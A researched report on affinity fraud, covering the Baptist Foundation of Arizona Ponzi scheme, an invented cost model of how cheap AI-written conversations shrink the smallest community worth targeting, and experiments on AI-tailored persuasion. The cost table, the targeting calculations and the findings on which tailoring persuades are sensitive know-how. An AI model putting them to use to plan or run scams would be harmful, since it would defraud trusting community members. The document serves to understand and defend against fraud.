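# AI-personalized affinity fraud against ideological and financial communities

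## What affinity fraud is and how it worked before generative AI

Affinity fraud is fraud that exploits the trust within a group. The person running it belongs to the group, pretends to belong, or wins over its respected members. One of the largest American cases is the Baptist Foundation of Arizona (BFA), a charity attached to the Arizona Southern Baptist Convention, which sold investments to churchgoers for years and filed for bankruptcy in November 1999. The Baptist Press article *Arizona Baptist Foundation announces liquidation plans* reports that the foundation listed liabilities of $640 million, of which 13,000 investors claimed about $590 million. Estimates of its assets ranged from $160 million to $200 million. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, which represented investors against the foundation's auditor, puts the listed assets higher, at about $290 million. The range is unsurprising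 because most of BFA's assets were real estate that would not sell quickly.

The investments BFA offered looked like savings products that also supported a good cause. Individuals and church treasuries lent it money at interest rates several points above those on federally insured deposits, but the loans were uninsured. BFA's managers told lenders in a brochure that "your investment actually touches the lives of countless numbers." *The Moneychangers*, a 1998 investigation by the weekly newspaper Phoenix New Times, found that BFA itself had given about $1.3 million to Southern Baptist causes in fifty years. It spent $16 million on salaries in 1996 alone. Far more had gone to real estate, through nearly $140 million in loans to companies that one sitting director and two former directors controlled.

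In 1996 the foundation owed interest on $335 million and earned interest on $173 million. It covered the gap with money from new investors, which made it a Ponzi scheme, in which a promoter pays earlier investors with later investors' money so that a business with little or no profit looks successful. Executives kept up this appearance by moving money-losing property to affiliated companies that investors had never heard of. One board member, Harold Friend, admitted in a plea agreement that he had inflated the financial statements from 1989 onward, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Fact Sheet on Baptist Foundation of Arizona Criminal Case*.

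### How the mechanism works

The promoter first has to get inside the group, which can take months. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, gives a fictional example in its *Informed Investor Advisory* of November 2019. A newcomer called Jim joins a congregation, gets to know the parishioners, reads scripture and occasionally gives the sermon before he mentions an investment. BFA's people could skip this stage because they already belonged to the community. Its president, Bill Crotts, had succeeded his father, a pastor, in the job. The evangelical magazine Christianity Today reported in 1999 that the sales representatives were mostly Southern Baptist church members, and in *Investor Fury* (2001) that many were pastors or former pastors.

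The promoter next gets an endorsement from someone the group already trusts. The *Investor Alert* on affinity fraud from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns that promoters commonly enlist respected leaders, who may not know the investment is a sham. Fraudsters call such a person a "songbird", according to Religion Unplugged's *Mormons (And People Of Faith In General) More Likely To Be Fraud Victims*. The promoter makes sure the songbird gets paid, which convinces the songbird that the investment is real, and the songbird then gives testimonials. A deceived songbird is probably more useful to the promoter than an accomplice, because friends who look for signs of lying will find none.

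According to Phoenix New Times' *Fraudulent Practices*, BFA's board chairman, the pastor Berry Norwood, persuaded investors to lend by saying their money was safe. It is hard to establish how much he understood. Former directors told the paper that Crotts kept most of the 21-member board uninformed until 1996, when the auditors insisted on full disclosure, and that the board was not upset even then. Clergy were among those who lost money. Richard Kimsey, a Baptist pastor, invested $100,000 a few days before the state's action became public.

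Early payouts then build trust. Desiree, the parishioner in NASAA's story, gives Jim a cheque for $2,000 and receives her interest on time. She gives him the rest of her savings and tells her sister, who invests too. In 1998 BFA could still claim that it had never missed a payment. An investor has few better signs of honesty than a cheque that clears, and each satisfied investor becomes a sincere recruiter. BFA needed many of them. Its representatives looked for new money in Bible-study groups, in nursing homes and, even then, on the internet, according to Phoenix New Times' *Forgive Us Our Debts*.

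When payments falter, victims' silence gives the promoter more time. The SEC and NASAA both observe that victims often try to settle matters within the group instead of telling regulators. The SEC thinks this is most likely where a respected leader brought people in, which makes sense because complaining to the authorities also means accusing the leader. Some victims never stop believing in the promoter. *Mechanisms of Affinity Fraud Victimization*, by Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, cites a case with estimated losses above $12 million in which the promoter, Andrew Kelley, confessed and pleaded guilty. The prosecutor told the court that some investors still expected him to build a trading platform and repay everyone.

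BFA's leaders tried to maintain the silence. After the newspaper's first reports, Crotts wrote to current and prospective investors about "attacks from Satan" and asked them to pray with him about an assault on their common faith. Accountants and a lawyer had resigned over the deals, some with written warnings of fraud, but Norwood said they had failed to understand the transactions. Outsiders ended the scheme. The state began investigating after the newspaper's series, and in August 1999 its securities regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, ordered BFA to stop selling securities. Without new money, BFA collapsed within three months.

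The Baptist Foundation case shows that the people running an affinity fraud can share their victims' faith, and perhaps believe most of what they tell investors. A jury convicted Crotts and the foundation's lawyer, Thomas Grabinski, of fraud in 2006. Neither man had personally profited from the investors' losses, which made the verdicts harder to win, according to the state attorney general in *Terry Goddard Applauds Verdicts in Baptist Foundation Trial* (2006). The judge believed they had meant to help Baptist charities but still sentenced Crotts to eight years and Grabinski to six. The Arizona Daily Star reported that many former investors pleaded for leniency, and one said the men had been "railroaded".

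### Why some communities lose more

Utah has the worst reputation in the United States for this kind of crime. Jordan Maglich, a Florida attorney, compiled a national database of Ponzi schemes from news sources, and Mark Pugsley, a Salt Lake City lawyer, divided each state's count by its population. Utah had 1.35 schemes per 100,000 people from 2008 to 2018, and Florida was second with 0.51, according to Deseret News' *Does Utah deserve the title fraud capital of the United States*.

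Pugsley, who has spent 25 years helping people recover losses, thinks Utahns trust too easily, especially when the seller shares their religious affiliation or belongs to their ward, the local congregation of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Maglich puts more weight on how promoters get the approval of fellow believers and then use the faith as a distribution network.

The rate alone is not enough to show which of them is right. The database generally includes only Ponzi schemes of $1 million or more. Pugsley estimates that other affinity frauds and investment scams cost Utah residents $500 million, on top of more than $1.5 billion in the Ponzi cases. The database also counts Ponzi schemes that did not spread through a congregation. The rate also depends on how many schemes are discovered. Utah has an SEC regional office that serves no other state, which may bring more schemes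 to light there, while victims who keep quiet lower the rate.

*Scams in Zion, Part III* (2023), on the Latter-day Saint blog Times and Seasons, made another per-person count, apparently from the same database, and again ranked Utah first. But an earlier part of the series found less fraud in counties with many Latter-day Saints. Both findings can be true if close-knit congregations suffer less fraud overall but more of the kind that spreads by personal recommendation.

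In spring 2020, Dearden and his colleagues asked 1,030 Americans to choose between two men to invest with. Jim was a stockbroker with a finance degree who expected about 6 percent a year. Andrew was a well-respected member of the respondent's church, with no known qualifications, who said his machine-learning software traded commodity futures and would return 50 to 300 percent. Respondents chose Andrew 36 percent of the time. Each extra point on a 21-point religiosity scale raised the odds of choosing him by about 4 percent. General trust in people had no statistically significant effect, which fits poorly with the idea that victims are simply too trusting. Each additional year of age lowered the odds of choosing Andrew by about 2 percent, so if fraudsters seek out the elderly, it may be for their savings.

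These results deserve only modest weight. Andrew differed from Jim simultaneously in the church tie, the mutual friends and the enormous promised return, so nobody can tell how much of the 36 percent was due to the church tie. No respondent risked any money, and the statistical models explained very little of the variation between people. A version in which a stranger made Andrew's offer would have been far more informative.

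Wealth and sophistication do not protect investors from affinity fraud. Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose Ponzi scheme ran for decades until 2008, drew in Jewish foundations and organisations, and Dearden and his colleagues describe his crime as an affinity fraud that is seldom recognised as one. They put its size at roughly $50 billion, while Deseret News uses $17 billion. The larger totals usually include the invented profits on clients' statements. An affinity fraud can also spread beyond the community where it starts. In *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets*, Blois and Ryan (2013) argue that trust between people with common interests can carry a fraud into impersonal settings, such as dealings between organisations, because some people are active in both. The Justice Department has counted more than 40,000 Madoff victims in its compensation programme, most of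 them small investors. They have recovered nearly 94 percent of their losses, which is unusually high; BFA's investors could expect a little over 70 percent.

Damage from affinity fraud spreads through the same social ties as the recommendations did. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) compared communities by how exposed they were to Madoff's fraud. Residents of exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into banks. Exposed advisers were more likely to close, so the fraud also harmed advisers who had no part in it. The evidence suggested that the loss of trust spread through social networks.

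### Membership, pretence and targeting

People often use "affinity fraud" for three different situations without distinguishing them. In the first, the promoter belongs to the targeted group, as in an SEC case where a man from the Persian-Jewish community of Los Angeles ran a $7.5 million Ponzi scheme among its members. In the second, the promoter only pretends to belong, as NASAA's Jim does. In the third, a seller picks an audience by age or interest and claims no tie to it.

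A fraud is an affinity fraud if the fraudster belongs to the group, pretends to belong, or is an outsider who wins over a respected member, because in each case the victims rely on their trust in one another. Targeting people by shared interest alone is not enough. The SEC uses the term more broadly. Its alert treats the elderly as a group and includes a telephone sales operation that pressed seniors, among others, to invest in technology supposedly meant for the Super Bowl. Those victims were in the same age bracket, but they did not buy because other pensioners vouched for the callers, so this was ordinary targeted fraud.

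Some online groups count as affinity groups and others don't. NASAA includes forums where people gather around a shared belief, interest or goal. That seems right where members have come to know and rely on one another, but people on a mailing list of past gold coin buyers don't have those ties.

### Three forms that recur

Affinity fraud through newsletters and investment clubs most closely resembles the church case. A newsletter writer may share a faith or political outlook with subscribers, who then treat a stock tip as advice from an ally. In an investment-club scam, the fraudster creates and joins a chat group that poses as a club of investors, where a supposed expert and fake members promote a fraudulent platform or stock. A newcomer sees members thanking the expert and comparing gains, and may be one of the few real people there. The scam still relies on the newcomer's trust in the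 group.

In a pump and dump, promoters buy a share or crypto token that few people trade, so that modest buying moves its price sharply. They then talk it up and sell to the people they have persuaded. The rising price serves the same purpose as BFA's interest cheques, since early buyers see a gain and tell others. The scheme is affinity fraud when the promoter is a trusted voice in an existing community, but not when strangers send out mass messages about the share.

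In a romance-investment scam, also called romance baiting or pig butchering, the scammer builds a friendship or romance with one person online, often over weeks, and then steers them to a fake investment. The victim trusts the scammer's advice because of this relationship, so the two need not share a community. The scam overlaps with affinity fraud when the scammer also poses as a fellow believer or fellow emigrant to exploit the victim's trust in that community.

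These forms use two kinds of tailoring. Group tailoring fits a message to the beliefs, vocabulary and concerns of a whole community, as in BFA's brochure, which used the same text about missions and new churches for every Baptist reader. Individual tailoring fits the message to what the sender knows about one person, such as a recent divorce or a worry about a pension. One writer could produce the brochure once for all its readers, but a courtship needed someone to write to each victim.

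### What generative models produce

Generative models are AI systems that learn patterns from large collections of text, sound or images and produce new material of the same kind. A large language model (a "model" for short) is one trained on text. It can write a market commentary in the style of a Baptist newsletter or a libertarian forum and translate it into Spanish or Vietnamese. Translation matters in immigrant communities, where, as NASAA notes, language barriers lead newcomers to rely on established members.

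Other models imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, or generate video. The output is called a deepfake when it shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A language model can also hold a conversation, answering each message based on the earlier ones and staying in an assigned character, and it can do this with many people at once.

These abilities help with some parts of the old mechanism more than others. Fluent text makes it easier to pose as a member wherever the group communicates in writing, and a deepfake can fabricate a leader's endorsement. A model can also play the other members of an investment club. It cannot easily replace a pastor whom a congregation has known for twenty years, and BFA relied on that kind of history. Paying investors real money costs as much as before, although a fake trading platform can show them a growing balance at no cost.

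## How cheap text changes the economics of targeting a community

A scammer who wants to defraud a small community has to earn back the cost of getting into it. In online fraud, much of that cost has been labour, because somebody has to answer everyone who writes back. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), from Microsoft Research, uses that labour cost to explain why scammers named a country so closely associated with fraud. In these emails, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and later asks for money to release it. On one website that collects them, 51 percent placed the fortune in Nigeria and another 34 percent in some other West African country. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have done better to name another country, such as Portugal.

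Herley argues that the scammer wants replies only from people likely to pay. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange of emails and sometimes phone calls, and most people who reply will back out before they pay. An absurd story puts off nearly all of them at the start, and the few who still write back are much more likely to pay. Herley calculates that if one in every hundred people the scammer talks to would pay, talking to all of them is profitable only if a payment earns him more than 99 times what a wasted conversation costs.

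*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a critique in Cognition and Culture, points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The crude emails may come from beginners who lack the resources for anything better and mostly fail, while a few scammers with better stories make the money.

His premise that wasted conversations hurt scammers has better support. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model plays a potential victim and chats with real scammers. In most conversations, the scammer at some point tested whether the target was genuine. One scammer complained in Nigerian slang, in a message he probably meant for a colleague, that "It costs us money to waste time with him".

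Herley also considered the case where a conversation costs the scammer nothing. The scammer should then pursue everyone, as spammers do. Language models bring the cost of long conversations closer to zero. Once conversations are that cheap, the absurd story only drives away people who might have paid, and a believable opener written for a particular community should earn more.

### The smallest community worth attacking

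Suppose a scammer approaches every member of a community, such as a forum or a public group page. A share r of them reply, and a share s of those who reply end up paying. Each payer loses L, of which the scammer keeps a part k after laundering. Every conversation costs c, whether or not it ends in a payment, and every approach costs a. The profit per person approached is then

r(s·k·L − c) − a

Before approaching anyone, the scammer also has to learn to pass as a member, which means knowing which words members use, whom they admire, and what they already suspect about banks or the government. Learning this has a one-time cost, F, for each community. A community is worth attacking only if its size multiplied by the profit per person is at least F.

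In this invented example, 2 percent of the members approached reply, and 1 percent of those who reply pay. Each payer loses $20,000, of which the scammer keeps 70 percent, so the average replier brings the scammer $140. If paid staff hold the conversations at $100 each, $40 of that is left. Because only one member in fifty replies, this comes to 80 cents per person approached, or 75 cents after the five-cent cost of the approach. If learning the community costs $15,000, the scammer has to approach 20,000 members to break even.

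| Who does the work (all figures invented) | c | F | Profit per person | Smallest community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | $100 | $15,000 | $0.75 | 20,000 |
| Paid staff, with a model supplying knowledge of the group | $100 | $500 | $0.75 | about 670 |
| A model holds the conversations, people study the group | $10 | $15,000 | $2.55 | about 5,900 |
| A model does both | $10 | $500 | $2.55 | about 200 |
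| Coerced workers | $12 | $15,000 | $2.51 | about 6,000 |
| Coerced workers, with a model supplying knowledge of the group | $12 | $500 | $2.51 | about 200 |

The last two rows describe scam compounds, the guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams. Their labour is already cheap, so replacing workers with a model saves them $2 a conversation and barely changes which communities they can profitably target. They save mainly on F, the cost of sounding like a member, and they can get nearly all of that saving by having workers use a model.

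*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about hacking. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. A model that finds easy flaws cheaply makes obscure software worth attacking too.

The same formula shows when Herley's filter becomes less profitable than a believable opener. Suppose an absurd opener cuts replies from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but 5 percent of the people who still reply pay. At $100 a conversation, the absurd opener earns $1.15 per person approached and the believable one earns 75 cents. At $10, the absurd opener earns $1.33 and the believable one earns $2.55. The two break even at about $78 a conversation. So if Herley is right, far-fetched stories should become rarer as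 conversations get cheaper. His critic would expect the same change because a model also improves the writing of weak scammers, so a drop in crude emails won't settle which of them was right.

Herley thought small groups of targets were safer than large ones. In one of his examples, a scammer profitably pursues 34 percent of the people who would pay. If those people are instead split evenly among twenty different scams, the scammer pursues only about 2 percent. But his scammer has to search the whole population again for each kind of victim. A church directory or a political forum already identifies the people to approach, so this protection is probably much weaker for communities than for scattered individuals. The protection for small communities has come from F, which Herley's analysis leaves out.

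The break-even size of 200 members is only useful to a scammer who can attack hundreds of communities, though. A community that size would produce about four replies and 0.04 payments on average, so about 24 in 25 would yield no payment. A scammer who attacked 25 of them would spend about $13,700 in the hope of one $14,000 payment, and would have more than a one in three chance of getting none. Herley likewise argues that scammers on a budget must stick to safer targets than the average return would justify.

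The formula also treats members as if they decided separately, although in an affinity fraud they influence one another. One satisfied investor can recruit others, which would make a small community worth far more than the formula implies, but one sceptic can also expose the impostor to everyone. Carlini and colleagues think a model's mistakes do a hacker little harm, because if a tenth of the attempts fail, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. In a close community, a scammer could lose every member through a single mistake.

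### What messages and conversations cost

Published costs for a single message are at or below the invented five cents. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of a tailored phishing email, one that tries to trick a particular person into clicking a link or giving up a password, at under a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported about four cents for a tool that also researched the recipient online, plus a cent for replacing sender domains before spam filters caught them. People doing the same research and writing by hand took 34 minutes per target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that 10 to 15 of a target's Instagram posts gave a model enough to personalise an email.

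At a few cents a message, the main cost of an approach is no longer the text but probably the account that sends it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to workers from scam compounds, the identities they used to set up social media profiles cost $70 to $100 each. If a platform closed such an account after 500 approaches (another invented number), the identity would add 14 to 20 cents to the cost of each approach.

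Conversations cost more than emails, but still very little. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) estimated that an automated scam phone call would cost an attacker 39 cents, most of it for the synthetic voice, and that a successful one would cost between 50 cents and $1.16. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) put the cost of a successful simulated scam at under 75 cents. These calls were short, whereas a romance-investment scam can go on for weeks.

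CHATTERBOX gives a better idea of what long conversations cost. It talked with 568 scammers over seven weeks in the summer of 2025. Conversations that lasted more than ten turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days, and the longest had 487 messages. The language model cost $72.61 a month, or about 20 cents per scammer over the seven weeks.

That figure excludes the cost of phones and staff. A person checked each conversation after every ten messages from the scammer, or about three times in an average conversation, and also approved every photo and every move to another messaging app. CHATTERBOX also played the victim, which is easier because a victim can be vague and slow, while a scammer has to steer the conversation towards a payment. Even so, the hypothetical $10 seems higher than necessary. The exact amount hardly matters, because even if conversations were free, the smallest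 community worth attacking would only fall from 196 members to 182.

None of these studies measured F. The nearest published figure is the cost of building the phishing tool, which the 2024 phishing study put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. The study calculated that the tool would have to target 2,859, 10,213 or 54,123 people to pay for itself, depending on whether 7.9, 2.35 or 0.6 percent of clicks led to a payment. The calculation is the same as the one above. In the middle case, each email earns about $1.58 after costs, and $16,120 divided by $1.58 is about 10,200.

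The inputs are rough. The conversion rates come from legitimate marketing, the take of $136 per victim comes from industry estimates, and the time needed to turn a click into money is set to zero. A footnote warns that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. The scammer spends the $16,120 only once, though, which matters for small communities. Targeting a second one costs only what it takes to adjust the same tool to its vocabulary, so an F of $500 is believable, but it is still a guess.

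Boston Consulting Group's *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* (Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues, 2026) goes further, estimating that the cost of running scams could fall by 90 percent or more once AI systems can run them from start to finish. That happens to match the invented drop from $100 to $10 a conversation, but the paper shows no calculation. A cut that large in total costs would also have to include the cost of laundering, which cheap text does not reduce.

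Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 compound insiders between 2022 and 2025. Some said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and that this was the main obstacle to automating whole conversations. This seems to conflict with the 20-cent figure. Part of the explanation may be that CHATTERBOX ran on an open-weight model, with large discounts for text the provider had already processed, while the compounds relied mostly on commercial services. A worker trapped in debt who handles dozens of chats also costs his captors very little per chat. The interviews about AI date from late 2024 and 2025, so model prices may have fallen since.

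But suppose the insiders were right and still are, and a conversation run by a model costs $24, twice the invented price of one held by a coerced worker. With F at $500, the smallest community worth attacking would have about 220 members. Workers without a model would still need a community of 6,000 members. So for a small community, it makes little difference whether a person or a model does the chatting, as long as a model supplies the knowledge of the group. The compounds already combine the two, since workers hold the conversations and use ChatGPT to polish their tone and translate.

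### Getting the money out

Cheap conversation doesn't help fraudsters collect the money. Herley noted that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage mules, who pass the money through their own accounts.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scammer whose scarce resource is mule accounts, which receive the victims' money. The scammer starts with 50 accounts and talks to a mix of real victims and decoys, which are AI systems that pose as victims to learn where the money goes. Each time a decoy gets an account's details, the scammer loses that account. The scammer ran out of accounts in all 16 simulated campaigns.

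In the simulation, making conversations eight times cheaper raised the scammer's average earnings per conversation from 29.3 to 40.1 arbitrary units. But it also kept the scammer talking to decoys for longer, so the scammer's accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758. Total earnings were about 22,000 units in both cases. Contacting eight times as many people a day only ended the campaign sooner. Satyam and colleagues built in this limit by giving the scammer no way to replace lost accounts, and they present the results as evidence about incentives rather than as forecasts.

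In the simulation, spreading the same number of decoys across eight times as many contacts let the scammer get through 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 and earn about seven times as much in total. This is bad for small communities, because whoever runs decoys will probably put them on large platforms, and a forum with 200 members is unlikely to have one. Scamming became unprofitable only when decoys made up more than 55 to 60 percent of everyone the scammer contacted, which would be hard to achieve.

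The formula handles laundering badly, since k only measures the share a gang loses to it. A gang that can launder only fifty payments a month gains little from reaching more people who would pay. It can instead use cheap text to find the fifty richest victims, who may well not be in small communities. The number of skilled staff could impose a similar limit. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior workers still take over when it is time to get the money, because a mistake then would waste weeks of work.

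Some evidence comes from actual payments. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports a comparison by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions. Scam operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the rest, and received 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89. The operations with AI links therefore received about nine times as many transfers a day but only about four and a half times as much money. If both kinds ran for similar lengths of time, the average transfer to an operation with AI links was about half the size.

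The formula predicts smaller payments. With the invented numbers, a scammer who pays $100 per conversation needs victims who lose at least $14,600 each. At $10 per conversation, $1,800 is enough. Cheaper conversations would therefore expose poorer communities as well as smaller ones. But the comparison is only a correlation, and the larger gangs may have more money to spend on everything, including AI tools.

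### Standing and trust

F covers both knowing how members talk and having a place among them. A model supplies the first almost for free. In CHATTERBOX, a scammer talking to a persona from Baltimore who liked baseball worked in updates about the Baltimore Ravens, an American football team. A model could have caught that mistake.

Gaining standing takes time and, in some communities, a physical presence, which a model can't supply. For real insiders, such as the Baptist Foundation's sales representatives, F was always close to zero. Cheap text changes little for them but a lot for outsiders, especially in communities that exist only in writing, where standing consists mostly of a history of posts. Spokoyny and colleagues automated building that history too, by having their personas repost, like and follow. Scammers mostly haven't built one. The median scammer account that CHATTERBOX talked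 to was about 60 days old and had 18 followers.

Small communities may become less worth attacking as people grow more suspicious. Each scammer who floods a community makes its members warier of the next one but bears only a small part of the damage, so the flooding will probably continue well past the point where it hurts scammers as a group. If it cut the share of members who reply from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the smallest community worth attacking would grow from about 200 members to about 2,400, even with a model doing all the work. Members who stop answering strangers may rely more on people they already know, which wouldn't protect them from a promoter they know.

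## Experiments on whether messages tailored to beliefs persuade better

The profit formula assumes that scammers earn more when they sound like members of the community they target. If a good generic message worked just as well, they wouldn't need to spend money studying the group, and the danger would come from cheap text in general, tailored or not.

In affinity fraud, the scammer fits the argument to the reader, for example by presenting gold as protection from a government the reader distrusts, and also claims to belong to the reader's community. Researchers can test these two tactics separately. Many experiments have tested AI-written arguments fitted to the reader, but very few have tested AI posing as a fellow member.

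### Fitting the argument to the reader

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments that tested ChatGPT-written advertisements and political appeals on 1,788 people. The researchers tailored the messages to personality traits such as extraversion, or to moral values such as loyalty, and checked whether people with the matching trait or value found them more persuasive. Of the 33 effects they measured, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

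Most of these tests compared a message tailored to the recipient with one tailored to someone else. Extraverts preferred the iPhone advertisement for extraverts to the one for introverts, which could mean that the right message attracts people or that the wrong one puts them off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. The first study in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same problem, because its 1,244 participants gave higher ratings to real political ads that suited their personality but saw no neutral ad for comparison.

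Only the last of Matz's studies tested whether a tailored message beats a good generic one, which is the comparison that matters to a scammer. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people based on each person's most pronounced personality trait. People who saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant.

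Experiments on political opinions have mostly found that tailored messages persuade little or no better than generic ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 facts about each reader and found its tailored messages no more persuasive than its untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages on controversial American issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed that their result did not rule out gains from AI tailoring and said they expected other experiments to find some.

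Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find that tailored messages persuade better. They had 900 people in the United States debate subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81 percent, compared with a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

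But the 81 percent figure comes from comparing GPT-4 given personal facts with people who had none. Measuring what tailoring added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without those facts. The original paper reported a significant difference in that comparison too, but it came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) puts the odds 49 percent higher with the facts, with a margin of error from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. Anyone who cites the 2025 paper as proof that personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive is relying on the result that this correction replaced.

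*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from tailoring far more precisely. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, most of which were trying to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on tailored conversations, and using another model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that person. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by about 9.4 points, so the gain from tailoring was about a twentieth of the total.

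Other choices mattered more. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the audience's core moral values made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did. A scammer writing for a church or a libertarian forum uses a similar appeal.

One reason may be that generic AI arguments are already very good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, apparently because they could bring in much more information in the same time. An argument that makes twenty points will probably include a few that suit any given reader. A model given no personal data also learns what the person thinks from their replies, so its "generic" arguments become partly tailored.

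### Investment advice and donations

Tailoring may help more when the subject is money. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, the researchers told it to tie every reply to something in the person's life, such as their job, income or household, and to draw on their values. In that half, 59 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of the others, and the tailored group's final rankings were closer on average to the model's. Matching the model's tone to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

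This gain is much larger than those in the political experiments, perhaps because the evidence supported any order of the three companies and few participants can have cared much which came first, so a small push was enough. Age and income also affect which shares suit someone, but they have little to do with whether pupils should wear uniforms. A scammer has the same advantage when explaining to a 68-year-old widow why a product is right for people who live on their savings.

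But tailoring had no measurable effect on how likely people said they were to invest. After the conversation, the gap in stated likelihood between the model's top and bottom picks had widened by about 27 points out of 100, whether or not the model used personal details. Those details affected which company people preferred, but a fraudster with a single fake platform to sell depends on people's willingness to invest.

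The tailoring worked in this experiment even though people noticed it. They did not rate the tailored model as more trustworthy or intelligent. In one of Matz's studies, telling readers that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reported a similar result with pop-up warnings on political ads.

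In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had participants read posts from six cancer charities and divide real money, though only ten cents each, between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote some posts for a general audience, some for the reader's combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some for a mismatched combination. Each tailored post addressed everyone with a given combination, so the tailoring was to groups rather than individuals.

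In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and generic ones 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same both times, so better AI writing cannot explain the gain in the second. Participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts as equally persuasive and its mismatched posts as less persuasive. A scammer who misjudges a community's beliefs would probably do better with generic messages.

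Only one of these experiments tested whether AI persuades better when it learns what a particular community likes. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the bots posted 1,783 comments, and the researchers counted a comment as successful when the original poster gave it a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind.

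AI comments tailored to the individual succeeded 18 percent of the time, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). All three kinds of AI comment succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The least successful kind came from a model further trained on comments the forum had already approved, and that training may have made the model worse at arguing. A scammer may still need a group's vocabulary to avoid looking like an outsider, but this experiment gives no sign that using that vocabulary makes the argument stronger.

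### Why the results differ

The table includes only comparisons between a tailored message or conversation and a generic one.

| Experiment | Tailored to | What it measured | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | Strongest personality trait | Price people said they would pay | $117 for a trip; not significant for sneakers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal attributes | Political opinion after one message | Not significant |
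| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | 49 percent higher odds; not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and demographics | Political opinion after a conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | None, then 2.6 percentage points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Life circumstances and values | Ranking of three shares | 59 percent changed it, against 35 percent |

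The gains seem largest where personal facts bear on the decision, as they do when choosing a holiday or a share. However, the experiments that found the largest gains had only a few hundred participants, and a small experiment can detect an effect only if it is large or inflated by chance. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), for example, found that personalisation increased opinion change in debates with an AI, but it had only 266 participants. Hackenburg's experiments were large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point.

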